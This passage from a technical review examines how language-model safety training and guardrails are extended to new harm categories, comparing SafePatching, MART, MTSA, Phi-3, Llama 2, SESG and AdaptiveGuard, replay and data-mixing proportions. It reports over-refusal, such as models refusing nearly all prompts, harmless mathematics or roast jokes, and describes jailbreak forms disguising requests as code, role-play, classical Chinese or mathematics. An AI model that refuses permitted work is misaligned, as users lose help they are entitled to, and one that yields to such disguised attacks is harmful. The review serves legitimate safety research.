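| Method | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.76% | 8% | 6.01 |
| GA | 3.10% | 27.07% | 2.65 |
| GA + Mismatch | 3.78% | 18.53% | 3.95 |
| NPO | 0% | 99.47% | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.38% | 4.33% | 5.99 |

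The other three methods produced fewer harmful answers than SafePatching, but they badly damaged the model. NPO produced no harmful answers because it refused nearly everything. The two GA methods had low conversation scores, which suggests that some of their apparent safety came from useless answers. Zhao and colleagues limited the amount of gradient ascent in their own method because too much of it makes a model produce empty text, which their classifier would not count as harmful. SafePatching cut harmful answers by two-thirds and left conversation scores almost unchanged, which makes it clearly the best of the four.

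It is harder to tell whether SafePatching prevented forgetting. Zhao and colleagues plot the separate steps for SafePatching and GA + Mismatch, and conclude that SafePatching stays effective throughout. But the table has only one BeaverTails score for each method, and the text gives no separate scores for old and new categories. A model could average near 8% by scoring 8% at every step, or by going from 3% to 8% to 14%. Even if its score stayed the same at each step, it could have become worse on drugs and better on misinformation.

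SafePatching could also cause a regression that the combined score could miss. At the third step, the over-refusal patch comes from training a copy of the model to give harmful answers about misinformation. If this patch weakens refusals in general, it could undo some of the earlier work on drugs and animal abuse. Zhao and colleagues gave the safety and over-refusal patches equal strength in this experiment, whereas in their main test of the same model the over-refusal patch was a fifth as strong as the safety patch.

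The comparison also lacks a model trained on all three categories together, so it cannot show how much safety was lost by training on them in sequence. Meta had already given Llama 2 extensive safety training, so the experiment strengthened existing behaviour in three areas, one after another. This is easier than teaching a model to refuse requests it has always complied with.

#### What 100 test prompts can show

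Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the 100 test prompts were for each category or for all three together. The published averages do not fit three tests of 100 prompts, since three whole-number percentages cannot average 8.38, so the size of the test is unclear.

If each version did answer 100 prompts, the main improvement would still be convincing. The fall from 24.76% to 8.38% is about 16 points, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent samples of that size is about 10. A regression in one category would be much harder to detect. If harmful answers about drugs doubled from 5% to 10%, the margin with 100 drug prompts per version would be about 7 points, so the result would be compatible with no change. If the 100 prompts were split evenly between three categories, the margin would be about 13 points.

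Even with a paired comparison, 100 prompts per category can rule out a collapse but not a modest loss.

### Systems that train in repeated rounds

Several other systems repeatedly train a model against new attacks. The new material is mostly new forms of attack or new requests within old categories, so these systems do not directly test adding a category. They do show how several rounds of safety training affect a model.

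Early examples include Meta's *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) and the "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft used for Phi-3 in 2024. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describe two newer systems.

| System | Rounds | Starting model in each round | Earlier safety data | Tests of old failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
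| MART | 4 | Last round's model | Not reused | Same 752 prompts every round, total score only |
| Phi-3 | Several, number not given | Not stated | All safety datasets mixed together | Red-team prompts, before and after the whole process |
| MTSA | 3 | Last round's model | New draw from one pool of requests each round | Same public tests every round, total scores only |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 2 | The original model | Probably kept | Six attack forms every round, scored separately |

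#### MART and MTSA: continuing from the last model

MART uses two language models: an attacker that writes prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a target that answers them. Scoring models rate each answer for safety and helpfulness. The target trains on its best answers, the attacker trains on the prompts that drew out harmful answers, and both go on to the next round.

Ge and colleagues began with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. In every round, they tested it on 752 held-out prompts covering every combination of harm category and attack style in their collection. The share of unsafe answers fell from 31.38% to 15.43%, 10.11%, 5.85% and finally 4.79%. On a separate public set of 2,312 prompts, it also fell in every round, from 26.73% to 6.92% overall.

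The scoring model that produced those percentages had also selected the training answers, so the target may partly have learned to write answers that this model scores well. Human reviewers found a smaller improvement on the 752 prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds.

Sequential training did not cause a general loss of safety here, even though each round used only its own data. One likely reason is that the rounds resembled each other. The attacker learned to write prompts similar to those that had worked before, probably in the same harm category and style, so the target kept training on familiar subjects, an accidental form of replay. An update devoted entirely to exam cheating would not revisit fraud in this way.

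The totals also don't rule out losses in particular categories. In the last round, the number of unsafe answers on the 752 prompts fell from 44 to 36. Training might have fixed eight failures and added none, or it might have fixed 20 and added 12 new ones, all of them about self-harm.

MTSA extends the idea to attacks that unfold over a whole conversation. In each of its three rounds, Guo and colleagues drew 600 harmful goals from a pool of 2,073, along with 1,000 harmless prompts. The conversations were new each time, but if every round drew from the full pool, about 29% of the goals in the second round would have already appeared in the first, and about half of those in the third would have appeared in an earlier round.

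Harmful answers on BeaverTails from Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, fell from 24.5% to 16.5%, then 14.0%, then 11.5%. Its conversation score on MT-Bench barely changed, from 6.76 to 6.78. *MTSA* shows the over-refusal rate on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1% in its table but reports an increase of 5.62% in its text, so the effect on harmless requests is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues also ran MART on the same model. Harmful answers on BeaverTails fell in every round, to 15.5%, but the MT-Bench score fell too, from 6.76 to 6.68, then 6.51, then 6.46. A Llama 2 model showed the same pattern, with its MT-Bench score dropping from 5.64 to 5.31. Because the loss in each round is small, a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every round and still end up with a noticeably worse model.

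#### Phi-3: mixing all the safety data

Microsoft trained Phi-3 on all its safety datasets together, so it appears to have added new examples to the old ones after each round of attacks and retrained on the full set. However, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* does not say whether each round started from the previous model or an earlier one.

The paper does say that Microsoft trained several candidates on different selections of data before choosing which to send to the red team. This is expensive, but it lets a developer compare data mixtures by their measured effects. The 75% average reduction in harmful content needs some caution, because Microsoft wrote part of the training data to fix risks that the red team had reported, then measured the reduction on that team's prompts. Without scores for each round, the figure also isn't enough to tell whether mixing in the old data prevented any regressions.

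#### Lifelong Safety Alignment: restarting from a fixed model

Wang and colleagues also set an attacker against a defender, but they retrain the defender from the same model in both rounds. They say they do this to reduce forgetting. The starting model, RR, was already among the most resistant to attack. Restarting from RR takes less work than restarting from a model without safety training, because RR's weights already contain the original safety behaviour and its training data isn't needed to recover it.

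Restarting erases what the defender learned in the previous round, so it has to relearn this from the later data. The system stores successful attacks and pairs them with refusals for training. The published algorithm adds to this store and never empties it, so the second round probably included attacks from the first, although Wang and colleagues do not say so directly. The training data also included 20,000 ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness.

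Of these systems, this one has the most useful tests of old failures, because it scores six known attack forms separately after each round. Five of them already succeeded against RR no more than 4% of the time, but the sixth, which disguises requests as computer code, succeeded 68.5% of the time. After the first round, the sixth attack's success rate fell to zero, and the highest rate for any of the six was 0.5%. After the second round, all six rates were zero.

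The defender also improved against attacks it had not trained on, though less evenly. An attack that adapts its wording to each model succeeded 100% of the time against RR, 96% against the defender after one round, and 38% after two. When the attacker wrote its own new prompts, with eight attempts at each goal, it succeeded on 73% of goals against RR and 7% against the final defender.

Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, from 56.2% for RR to 56.1% and then 56.3%. The individual tests tell a different story:

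| Test | RR | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 60.1% | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 57.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28.7% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| Detecting hate speech (ToxiGen) | 41.7% | 50.4% | 52.6% |

Restarting did not prevent forgetting. Mathematics scores fell by about 7 points and instruction-following scores by 6, with nearly all of the damage in the first of the two rounds. One would expect this from a restart, because each defender is only one training run away from RR, however many rounds came before. In Guo and colleagues' test of MART, where each round continued from the last, the conversation score kept falling. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models, data and tests, and two rounds are too few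 to establish a trend.

Wang and colleagues did not train a second defender that continued from the first round's model, so they cannot say how much the restart helped. They also trained on XSTest to discourage over-refusal, so it could no longer serve as an independent test of over-refusal. A defender that refused all questions about code, for example, could still reduce the code-based attack's success rate to zero.

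#### Llama 2: a loss despite restarting

Meta's experience with Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model, suggests that a model retrained from the base model can still lose old abilities if the old data is missing. Meta improved Llama 2-Chat through five rounds of training on human preferences, apparently going back to the same base model for each new version. It trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second. The third version was better overall but worse at some things earlier versions had done well, such as writing rhyming poems.

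In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training data. Meta reported that this largely solved the problem, but it published no figures. The model had lost a capability rather than a safety behavior, but a similar gap in the data could plausibly affect refusals.

Meta also watched for such losses while collecting human ratings for the next round. It had both the old and the new model answer the prompts, so it could compare them on fresh prompts using ratings it was already paying for. A safety team could do the same with the requests it collects for each harm category.

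## Preparing examples for the new category

Whether a developer restarts training or continues from the last model, the new category needs its own batch of examples. The batch should contain harmful requests with the desired answers, and harmless requests on the same topic with helpful answers. Both kinds should vary in wording and cover the languages that users write in. The developer must also check that the new labels do not contradict older ones in the training data.

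### Harmless requests on the same topic

Suppose a developer wants its model to stop helping people gamble. It writes 1,000 requests for betting systems and ways to cheat a casino, each with a refusal, and adds 1,000 questions about cooking and travel, each with a helpful answer. The rules "refuse requests that promote gambling" and "refuse anything about gambling" both fit every example. The second is probably easier to learn, because words like "casino" and "odds" identify the topic. The model may then refuse a student who asks why the house always wins, or a man who wants to help his brother stop betting.

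If the developer adds 1,000 questions like these with helpful answers, the topic rule gets a third of the 3,000 examples wrong, and only the rule about intent still fits them all.

Experiments on chat models support this reasoning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares two sets of harmless examples for general safety training. One set had about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The other had only 248, which GPT-4o wrote by removing only the harmful intent from the harmful training requests. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. The table gives results for a version of Llama 3 that started with almost no safeguards.

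| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Hard harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than Alpaca, a set almost 90 times larger, but the model also answered more harmful prompts. The near-total refusal of mathematics seems to depend on the training method, since a model trained by reinforcement learning refused no mathematics prompts with either set. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, that model still refused 98% with Alpaca and 57% with the matched examples, and even 57% is very high.

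*Safety for Whom?* comes closer to adding a category. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. Training on the refusals alone raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74% in one configuration. In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones.

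The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer prompts but wrongly complied with about 64 more. That is probably a good trade for political persuasion, but a developer might reject it for a category such as weapons.

### Answers, wording and languages

Each harmful request needs a refusal to train on, and the model may not produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. In *Safety for Whom?*, the model wrote its own refusals after being instructed to refuse, and a classifier checked them. After one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of the prompts had no acceptable refusal. Dropping these prompts would remove the requests the model is most likely to answer, which are probably the most useful ones for training. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share without an acceptable refusal to 0.20%.

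For harmless requests, the model's own checked answers also worked better than answers from an outside dataset. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers rose modestly. One likely reason is that an answer the model would have given anyway produces a small gradient, so training on it changes the model's other behaviour less.

The requests should vary in length, style and the kind of person asking. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse long, formal requests for betting advice but still answer short ones like "best roulette system?" *Safety for Whom?* reports that refusals were more reliable when the training prompts covered a planned range of lengths, with the largest difference on test prompts of two to eight words.

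Refusals learned in English also transfer poorly to some other languages, even within the same harm category, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). Transfer works better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Harmless requests need translating too. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and finds that safety training reduces usefulness more in most non-English languages than in English.

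Literal translation can spoil an example, since a reference to a local betting game may mean nothing elsewhere. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which generates paired examples in 60 languages, therefore requires the harmful intent to remain after translation and adaptation to local culture.

### Conflicts with older labels

In cumulative retraining, outdated answers, such as helpful replies to questions about betting systems, can contradict the new refusals. Suppose the same request appears a times with a refusal and b times with a helpful answer. If p is the model's probability of refusing, and each response counts as a single label, the loss on these examples is:

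−a log p − b log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability p = a/(a + b), where a is the number of new refusals and b is the number of old answers. With one new refusal and three old answers, training pushes the model towards refusing only 25% of the time, and more training steps will not help.

Public datasets make such conflicts more likely. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) points out that harm categories have no common standard, so each dataset defines its own. When *CourtGuard* (2026) relabeled an existing safety dataset under a different policy, some labels flipped, mostly in borderline cases where an answer gave neutral facts that could still help someone cause harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents another guardrail model, advises anyone with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain.

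The policy itself may also be vague. *CoPE* (2025) describes a way to check this before labelling begins. The developer writes the same rule in several ways, has a language model label examples under each version, and looks for labels that change. If "promotes gambling" and "encourages gambling" lead to different labels for a poker tutorial, the policy should define more clearly what it covers. The developer can then apply the final wording to old examples about gambling and correct any labels that conflict with it.

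### SESG, a guardrail that updates itself

The most complete example of this process is SESG, a system that updates a guardrail model for Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. The guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters and classifies requests and answers as harmful or harmless, while a separate model answers the users. SESG's developers reported the results themselves, and the scores probably would not carry over to a chatbot, because choosing between two labels is much simpler than writing a good answer.

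Between April and June 2026, SESG updated the guardrail in six rounds, from v0 to v6. Three rounds added harm categories: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The other three added attacks that disguise requests as classical Chinese, role-play or mathematics.

#### Finding a gap

Sangfor's "blue team", its defensive security staff, collects new attack forms from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. Sangfor learns of new harm categories mostly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the guardrail.

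SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning, and compares it with the ten most similar training examples, x′:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a familiar conversation scores near zero. SESG flags any conversation that scores above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores. About 1% of familiar traffic would also exceed that threshold, so SESG groups similar conversations and shows the blue team only groups of 30 or more. Ming and colleagues do not say how many of the threats this search found.

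The blue team confirms each threat and supplies a written description of the boundary between harmful and harmless, with at least 30 examples. For gambling, encouraging someone to gamble or coaching them to bet or cheat is harmful. Discussing gambling as a social problem, analysing it for fraud prevention and discouraging it are harmless.

#### Writing and checking the batch

Three language models then write about 4,000 examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless and, in most rounds, between Chinese and English. SESG uses different rules for the harmless half:

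- **New harm category.** Every harmless example must be on the same topic as the harmful ones and close to the boundary. For gambling, one example asks how banks can detect illegal flows of money.
- **New attack form.** Most harmless examples are ordinary requests rewritten in the new form, and 20–30% are close to the boundary. They teach the guardrail that classical Chinese, for instance, is not harmful in itself.

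In both cases, the harmless examples contain whatever feature the guardrail might mistake for proof of harm. *DARWIN Guard*, another guardrail, similarly trains on harmless prompts disguised in the same ways as its attacks.

The batch then goes through two layers of checks. The first covers each example's format and label. To check the labels, SESG turns the blue team's boundary into two sets of instructions, one for finding harmless material among the examples labelled harmful and the other for finding betting advice disguised as neutral analysis among those labelled harmless. A general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly here because a betting guide and a warning about betting share most of their words.

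The second layer checks the batch as a whole. Examples of a new attack form must cover all ten of Sangfor's broad harm categories and include the right share of difficult harmless requests. For a new harm category, all the harmless examples must be difficult. If a check fails, SESG rewrites or adds examples.

Ming and colleagues do not describe any check for conflicts with older labels. This could matter because SESG builds harmless examples of new attack forms from more than 50,000 ordinary requests that Sangfor labelled harmless. If any of those requests ask for betting advice, a training round after the one that added gambling could teach the guardrail to allow such advice again in role-play.

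#### Rebalancing toward the model's errors

SESG next runs the current guardrail eight times on every example. It calls an example "hard" if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. It keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. If H is the number of hard examples with a given label and E the number of easy ones, the number kept is:

H + min(ρH, E)

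The rate ρ is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other.

Before its gambling update, the guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard examples were harmful. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would have kept 1,520 + 380 = 1,900 harmful examples and 560 + 280 = 840 harmless ones. That is about 2.3 harmful examples for each harmless one, compared with 2.7 if SESG had kept only the hard examples.

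Ming and colleagues tested the alternatives. Their main measure is the F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful cases caught, FP the number of harmless cases blocked, and FN the number of harmful cases missed.

| Gambling examples kept | Number | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
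| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

Easy examples matter, and so does whether they are harmful or harmless. With SESG's rates reversed, the guardrail blocked about 32 of the 399 harmless test cases, compared with six at the original rates. But training on the whole batch worked nearly as well as training on SESG's selection, with a difference of about nine errors in 756 cases. On role-play, the two scored 98.46 and 98.44. The main benefit of rebalancing is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

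For role-play with hard examples only, the paper gives an F1 of 89.37, the same number as the percentage of harmful cases caught. The F1 calculated from that percentage and the false-alarm rate is about 93.6, so dropping the easy examples lowered the role-play F1 by about 5 points, not the reported 9.

#### Choosing what to do next

After training, SESG chooses one of three actions:

- **Write new data** if the F1 score on the new threat is below 90. After a second failure, people take over.
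- **Deploy** if the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points since the last version.
- **Train further** in all other cases, using reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data. The guardrail tries each example eight times, and the penalty is greater for missing harm than for a false alarm.

A normal round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work. Further training adds about eight hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

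#### Whether solved threats stayed solved

The published F1 scores form a retention matrix. Each column rises sharply when the guardrail first trains on that threat.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| v1 | 96.65 | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
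| v2 | 96.11 | 98.98 | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| v3 | 95.56 | 98.85 | 99.21 | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
| v4 | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 | 87.33 | 66.61 |
| v5 | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | 98.44 | 68.67 |
| v6 | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

Every version passed the 95-point deployment bar on its new threat, and every solved threat stayed above 95. The largest forgetting score is 1.42 points, for classical Chinese at v4. Scores on the three new harm categories never fell more than 0.83 points below their earlier best. The test for dangerous advice has only 184 cases, so the small changes there come from one or two errors.

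Results were less steady on an outside test, in which Ming and colleagues reproduced a published classical-Chinese attack and tried it on every version. The test contains only harmful cases, so there are no false alarms, and the drop in F1 score from 97.33 at v3 to 93.05 at v5 means that missed attacks rose from 26 to 65 out of 500. Across all versions, the number of misses went up and down without a clear trend. A threat can therefore look solved on a company's own traffic while protection against a close variant changes from one version to the next.

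v6 scored higher than v0 on five of six general safety tests and 0.24 points lower on the sixth. These are overall scores, not broken down by the ten broad harm categories that Sangfor already covered. Ming and colleagues also repeated all six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Scores for all the new threats ended above 95, and no general score fell by more than 1.7 points.

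Over the same two months, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over, although people still confirmed each threat at the start. SESG failed twice on the other threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues publish scores for only six of the 15 threats.

#### The comparison with AdaptiveGuard

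Ming and colleagues compare SESG with a guardrail that triggers its own updates. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built the original version from GPT-2, a small, older language model. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts. An unusual prompt triggers an update to a small set of added weights.

Yang and colleagues tested ten forms of attack but no new harm categories. Their updates used only harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts in their tests were in ordinary language, so a guardrail that learned to block everything written in a particular code would have done well. They also updated one model on all ten attacks in sequence, but scored it on each attack only right after the update for that attack, so the results do not show whether the model forgot earlier attacks.

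In the comparison with SESG, AdaptiveGuard came fairly close on the three new attack forms, with F1 scores of 92.52 to 94.49 against 96.24 to 97.87 for v6. It did much worse on the new harm categories:

| New harm category | AdaptiveGuard | SESG v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | 18.80 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous advice | 70.05 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 86.35 | 98.20 |

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged no examples of territorial claims or dangerous advice because they are worded like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard was not trained on them. For the other four threats, the detector flagged 20–60% of the examples, and Ming and colleagues let AdaptiveGuard train on the whole batch. The comparison therefore shows a serious weakness in the detector, but it cannot show whether AdaptiveGuard would have learned the two missed categories from the same data. SESG also had people to confirm its threats.

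The static guardrails in the study also did badly on territorial claims; one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored 0.88. A guardrail whose policy does not cover territorial claims cannot be expected to block a question about hot pot that places Chongqing in South Korea, though Ming and colleagues call such results blind spots.

#### What protects the older threats

Ming and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how each round starts. In their overview, training begins from the current version, v_n. In the more detailed sections, each round returns to the original Qwen3 base model and trains on all the data kept so far. They repeat the detailed account several times and explain that restarting lets Sangfor discard a bad round without affecting later ones. If this account is correct, SESG uses cumulative retraining with a restart, and v_n only helps select the new examples.

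The retained data probably includes the roughly 200,000 records used to train v0, because Ming and colleagues report about six hours of training on eight powerful processors, far more than a few thousand examples would need. If it does, examples of a new threat make up little more than 1% of the training data.

Even with the old data present, adding a threat in v5 initially lowered the guardrail's scores on all four earlier threats, which were 1.5 to 2.0 points below v4 after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning. Further training recovered most or all of the loss, and the gambling score ended slightly higher than before. But the score on mathematical disguises, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, dropped from 73.19 to 68.67.

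None of the experiments isolates the effect of keeping old data. The rebalancing tests change only the new batch, and both versions in the reinforcement-learning test had already trained on the old examples. AdaptiveGuard differs from SESG in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect. Removing the old data from SESG would not measure forgetting, because a model that restarts from the base would never have learned the old threats. A useful test would continue training from v5 twice, once with the old data and once without it, and compare the scores on the first five threats.

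## Setting the proportions of new, old and general examples

Once a developer has a batch of examples for a new category, they have to decide how much other data to mix with it. The model may lose some of its older refusals if most of the mixture is new examples, and may never learn the new category properly if most of it is old ones. Too much safety data, whether new or old, can also make the model overcautious or worse at ordinary tasks.

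### The three shares

The training examples in an update fall into three groups: new safety examples, replayed safety examples from earlier rounds, and general examples such as mathematics problems and everyday conversation. Each group's share is its fraction of all the examples, so:

λ_new + λ_replay + λ_general = 1

A mix of 2,000 new examples, 3,000 replayed and 5,000 general is 20% new, 30% replayed and 50% general, though replayed examples make up 60% of the safety data. Researchers use different denominators, which makes their percentages easy to misread. If a team adds 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones, it has added 10% more data, but safety examples are 9.1% of the total.

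A group's share of the stored examples does not determine how strongly it affects the model. Suppose a developer has stored 9,000 old examples and 1,000 new ones. If the training program draws equally often from both groups, half of what the model sees is new, and each new example comes up nine times as often as each old one. The developer can also multiply the loss on some examples by a constant. If s is how often training draws from a group and a is the multiplier on its loss, the weight of the new examples is:

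w = a_new s_new / (a_new s_new + a_old s_old)

With equal sampling and a doubled loss on new examples, w is two-thirds, although new examples are only a tenth of those in storage.

The way a program averages the loss also affects how much each type of example counts. Many programs average over tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A 40-token refusal then counts a tenth as much as a 400-token math solution, and a mixture with equal numbers of each gives the refusals only 9% of the weight. Other programs average each group separately. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) did this in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, where 500 of the 5,500 examples were replayed. A replay share is therefore hard to copy from one project to another without the sampling and loss settings.

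### How much old data prevents a loss

The earlier formula for a training step on blended data also gives a rough minimum for the old data. Leave general examples aside for now, and let w be the weight of the new examples and 1 − w the weight of the old ones, the reverse of its earlier use. If |g_old| is the length of the old gradient, the loss on the old category does not rise, to a first approximation, as long as:

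(1 − w)|g_old|² + w(g_old · g_new) ≥ 0

If the dot product is positive or zero, every mixture meets this condition. If it is negative, the developer needs some old data, and the amount depends on two things. One is how directly the gradients oppose each other, which their cosine measures on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The other is how long the new gradient is compared with the old one. If k is the cosine without its minus sign and r = |g_new|/|g_old|, the condition becomes:

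1 − w ≥ kr / (1 + kr)

If the old and new gradients are equally long and the cosine between them is −0.2, the old examples need at least 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, of the weight. If the old gradient is half as long as the new one, the minimum rises to 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%.

| Cosine | Equal lengths | Old gradient half as long | Old gradient a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
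| −0.2 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 66.7% |
| −0.5 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks. A model that already handles an old category well has a very small gradient for it, so at the start of an update almost no practical replay share would meet the condition. But the early losses are also tiny, and as the loss on the old category rises, the gradient from the replayed examples grows until it offsets the effect of the other examples.

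The replay share determines where this balance falls. If the cosine between the old and new gradients is −0.2 and old examples get 10% of the weight, the old loss stops rising when the old gradient is 1.8 times as long as the new one. With 30% of the weight, it stops at about 0.47 times. If the old loss curves upward equally in all directions, its increase grows with the square of the old gradient's length, so the increase at 10% is about 15 times the increase at 30%. This calculation assumes that the new gradient and the cosine stay the same, which they won't in a real run. It still explains why a modest amount of replay can prevent most of the forgetting but not all of it.

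General examples can add to the conflict, since most of them reward the model for doing what the user asks. The condition with all three groups is:

λ_replay|g_old|² + λ_new(g_old · g_new) + λ_general(g_old · g_general) ≥ 0

Suppose all the gradients have equal length, general examples make up half the mixture, and the old gradient has a cosine of −0.2 with the new gradient and −0.1 with the general one. Replay then has to make up at least 12.5% of all examples, which is a quarter of the safety data. If the general gradient didn't conflict with the old one, a sixth would be enough.

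Each old category also has its own gradient and therefore its own minimum. A mixture can satisfy the condition for nine old categories on average and still make the model worse on one of them. The gradients' lengths and the cosines between them vary with the categories, the model and the stage of training, so no single ratio can suit every update.

### Early experiments with the safety share

In the first experiments on proportions, the model learned safety and general helpfulness together, so it had no previously learned refusals to forget. These experiments tested the balance between safety and general data rather than between new and old safety data.

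In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, only 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, made the model substantially less harmful. Its scores on three standard ability tests barely changed even with 2,000.

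With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The test was small, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance. Bianchi and colleagues did not add matching harmless requests as they added refusals, so the experiment cannot show whether the overcaution came from the number of refusals or from the lack of harmless requests to balance them.

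Meta ran a much larger version for its chat model, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six models, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety examples therefore made up between zero and 10% of all the training data.

Average safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, and average helpfulness scores stayed level, which Meta suggests was because there was already plenty of helpfulness data. False refusals increased but remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% when all the safety data was used. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

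The published answers to one prompt show a change that an average helpfulness score would not. Asked for spicy jokes for a comedy roast, the version trained on 10% of the safety pool wrote an insult and added a reminder to be kind. The version trained on 25% began by refusing, then offered milder jokes. The version trained on the whole pool wrote no jokes.

The balance also depends on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, and that limiting both harmful answers and false refusals was harder with smaller models. A developer who finds a good mixture on a small model may therefore have to adjust it for a larger one.

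### What newer experiments add

Newer experiments confirm the trade-off but support different proportions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained models on 4,000 safety examples mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. More general data protected the models' abilities but reduced the safety gains. One would expect this if general examples and refusals pull the shared weights in partly opposite directions.

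A developer adding a category could easily add refusals without adding general examples to match. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes this mistake in training a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. Its developers raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but left the number of general examples unchanged. The share of general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

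Restoring the old proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers also added more helpful examples on that subject. These were quick checks, with 34 prompts for over-refusal and 16 for safety, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Cumulative retraining would cause the same drift unintentionally. If a developer starts with 10,000 safety and 10,000 general examples and adds 1,000 safety examples in each of ten updates, the general share drops from 50% to 33%.

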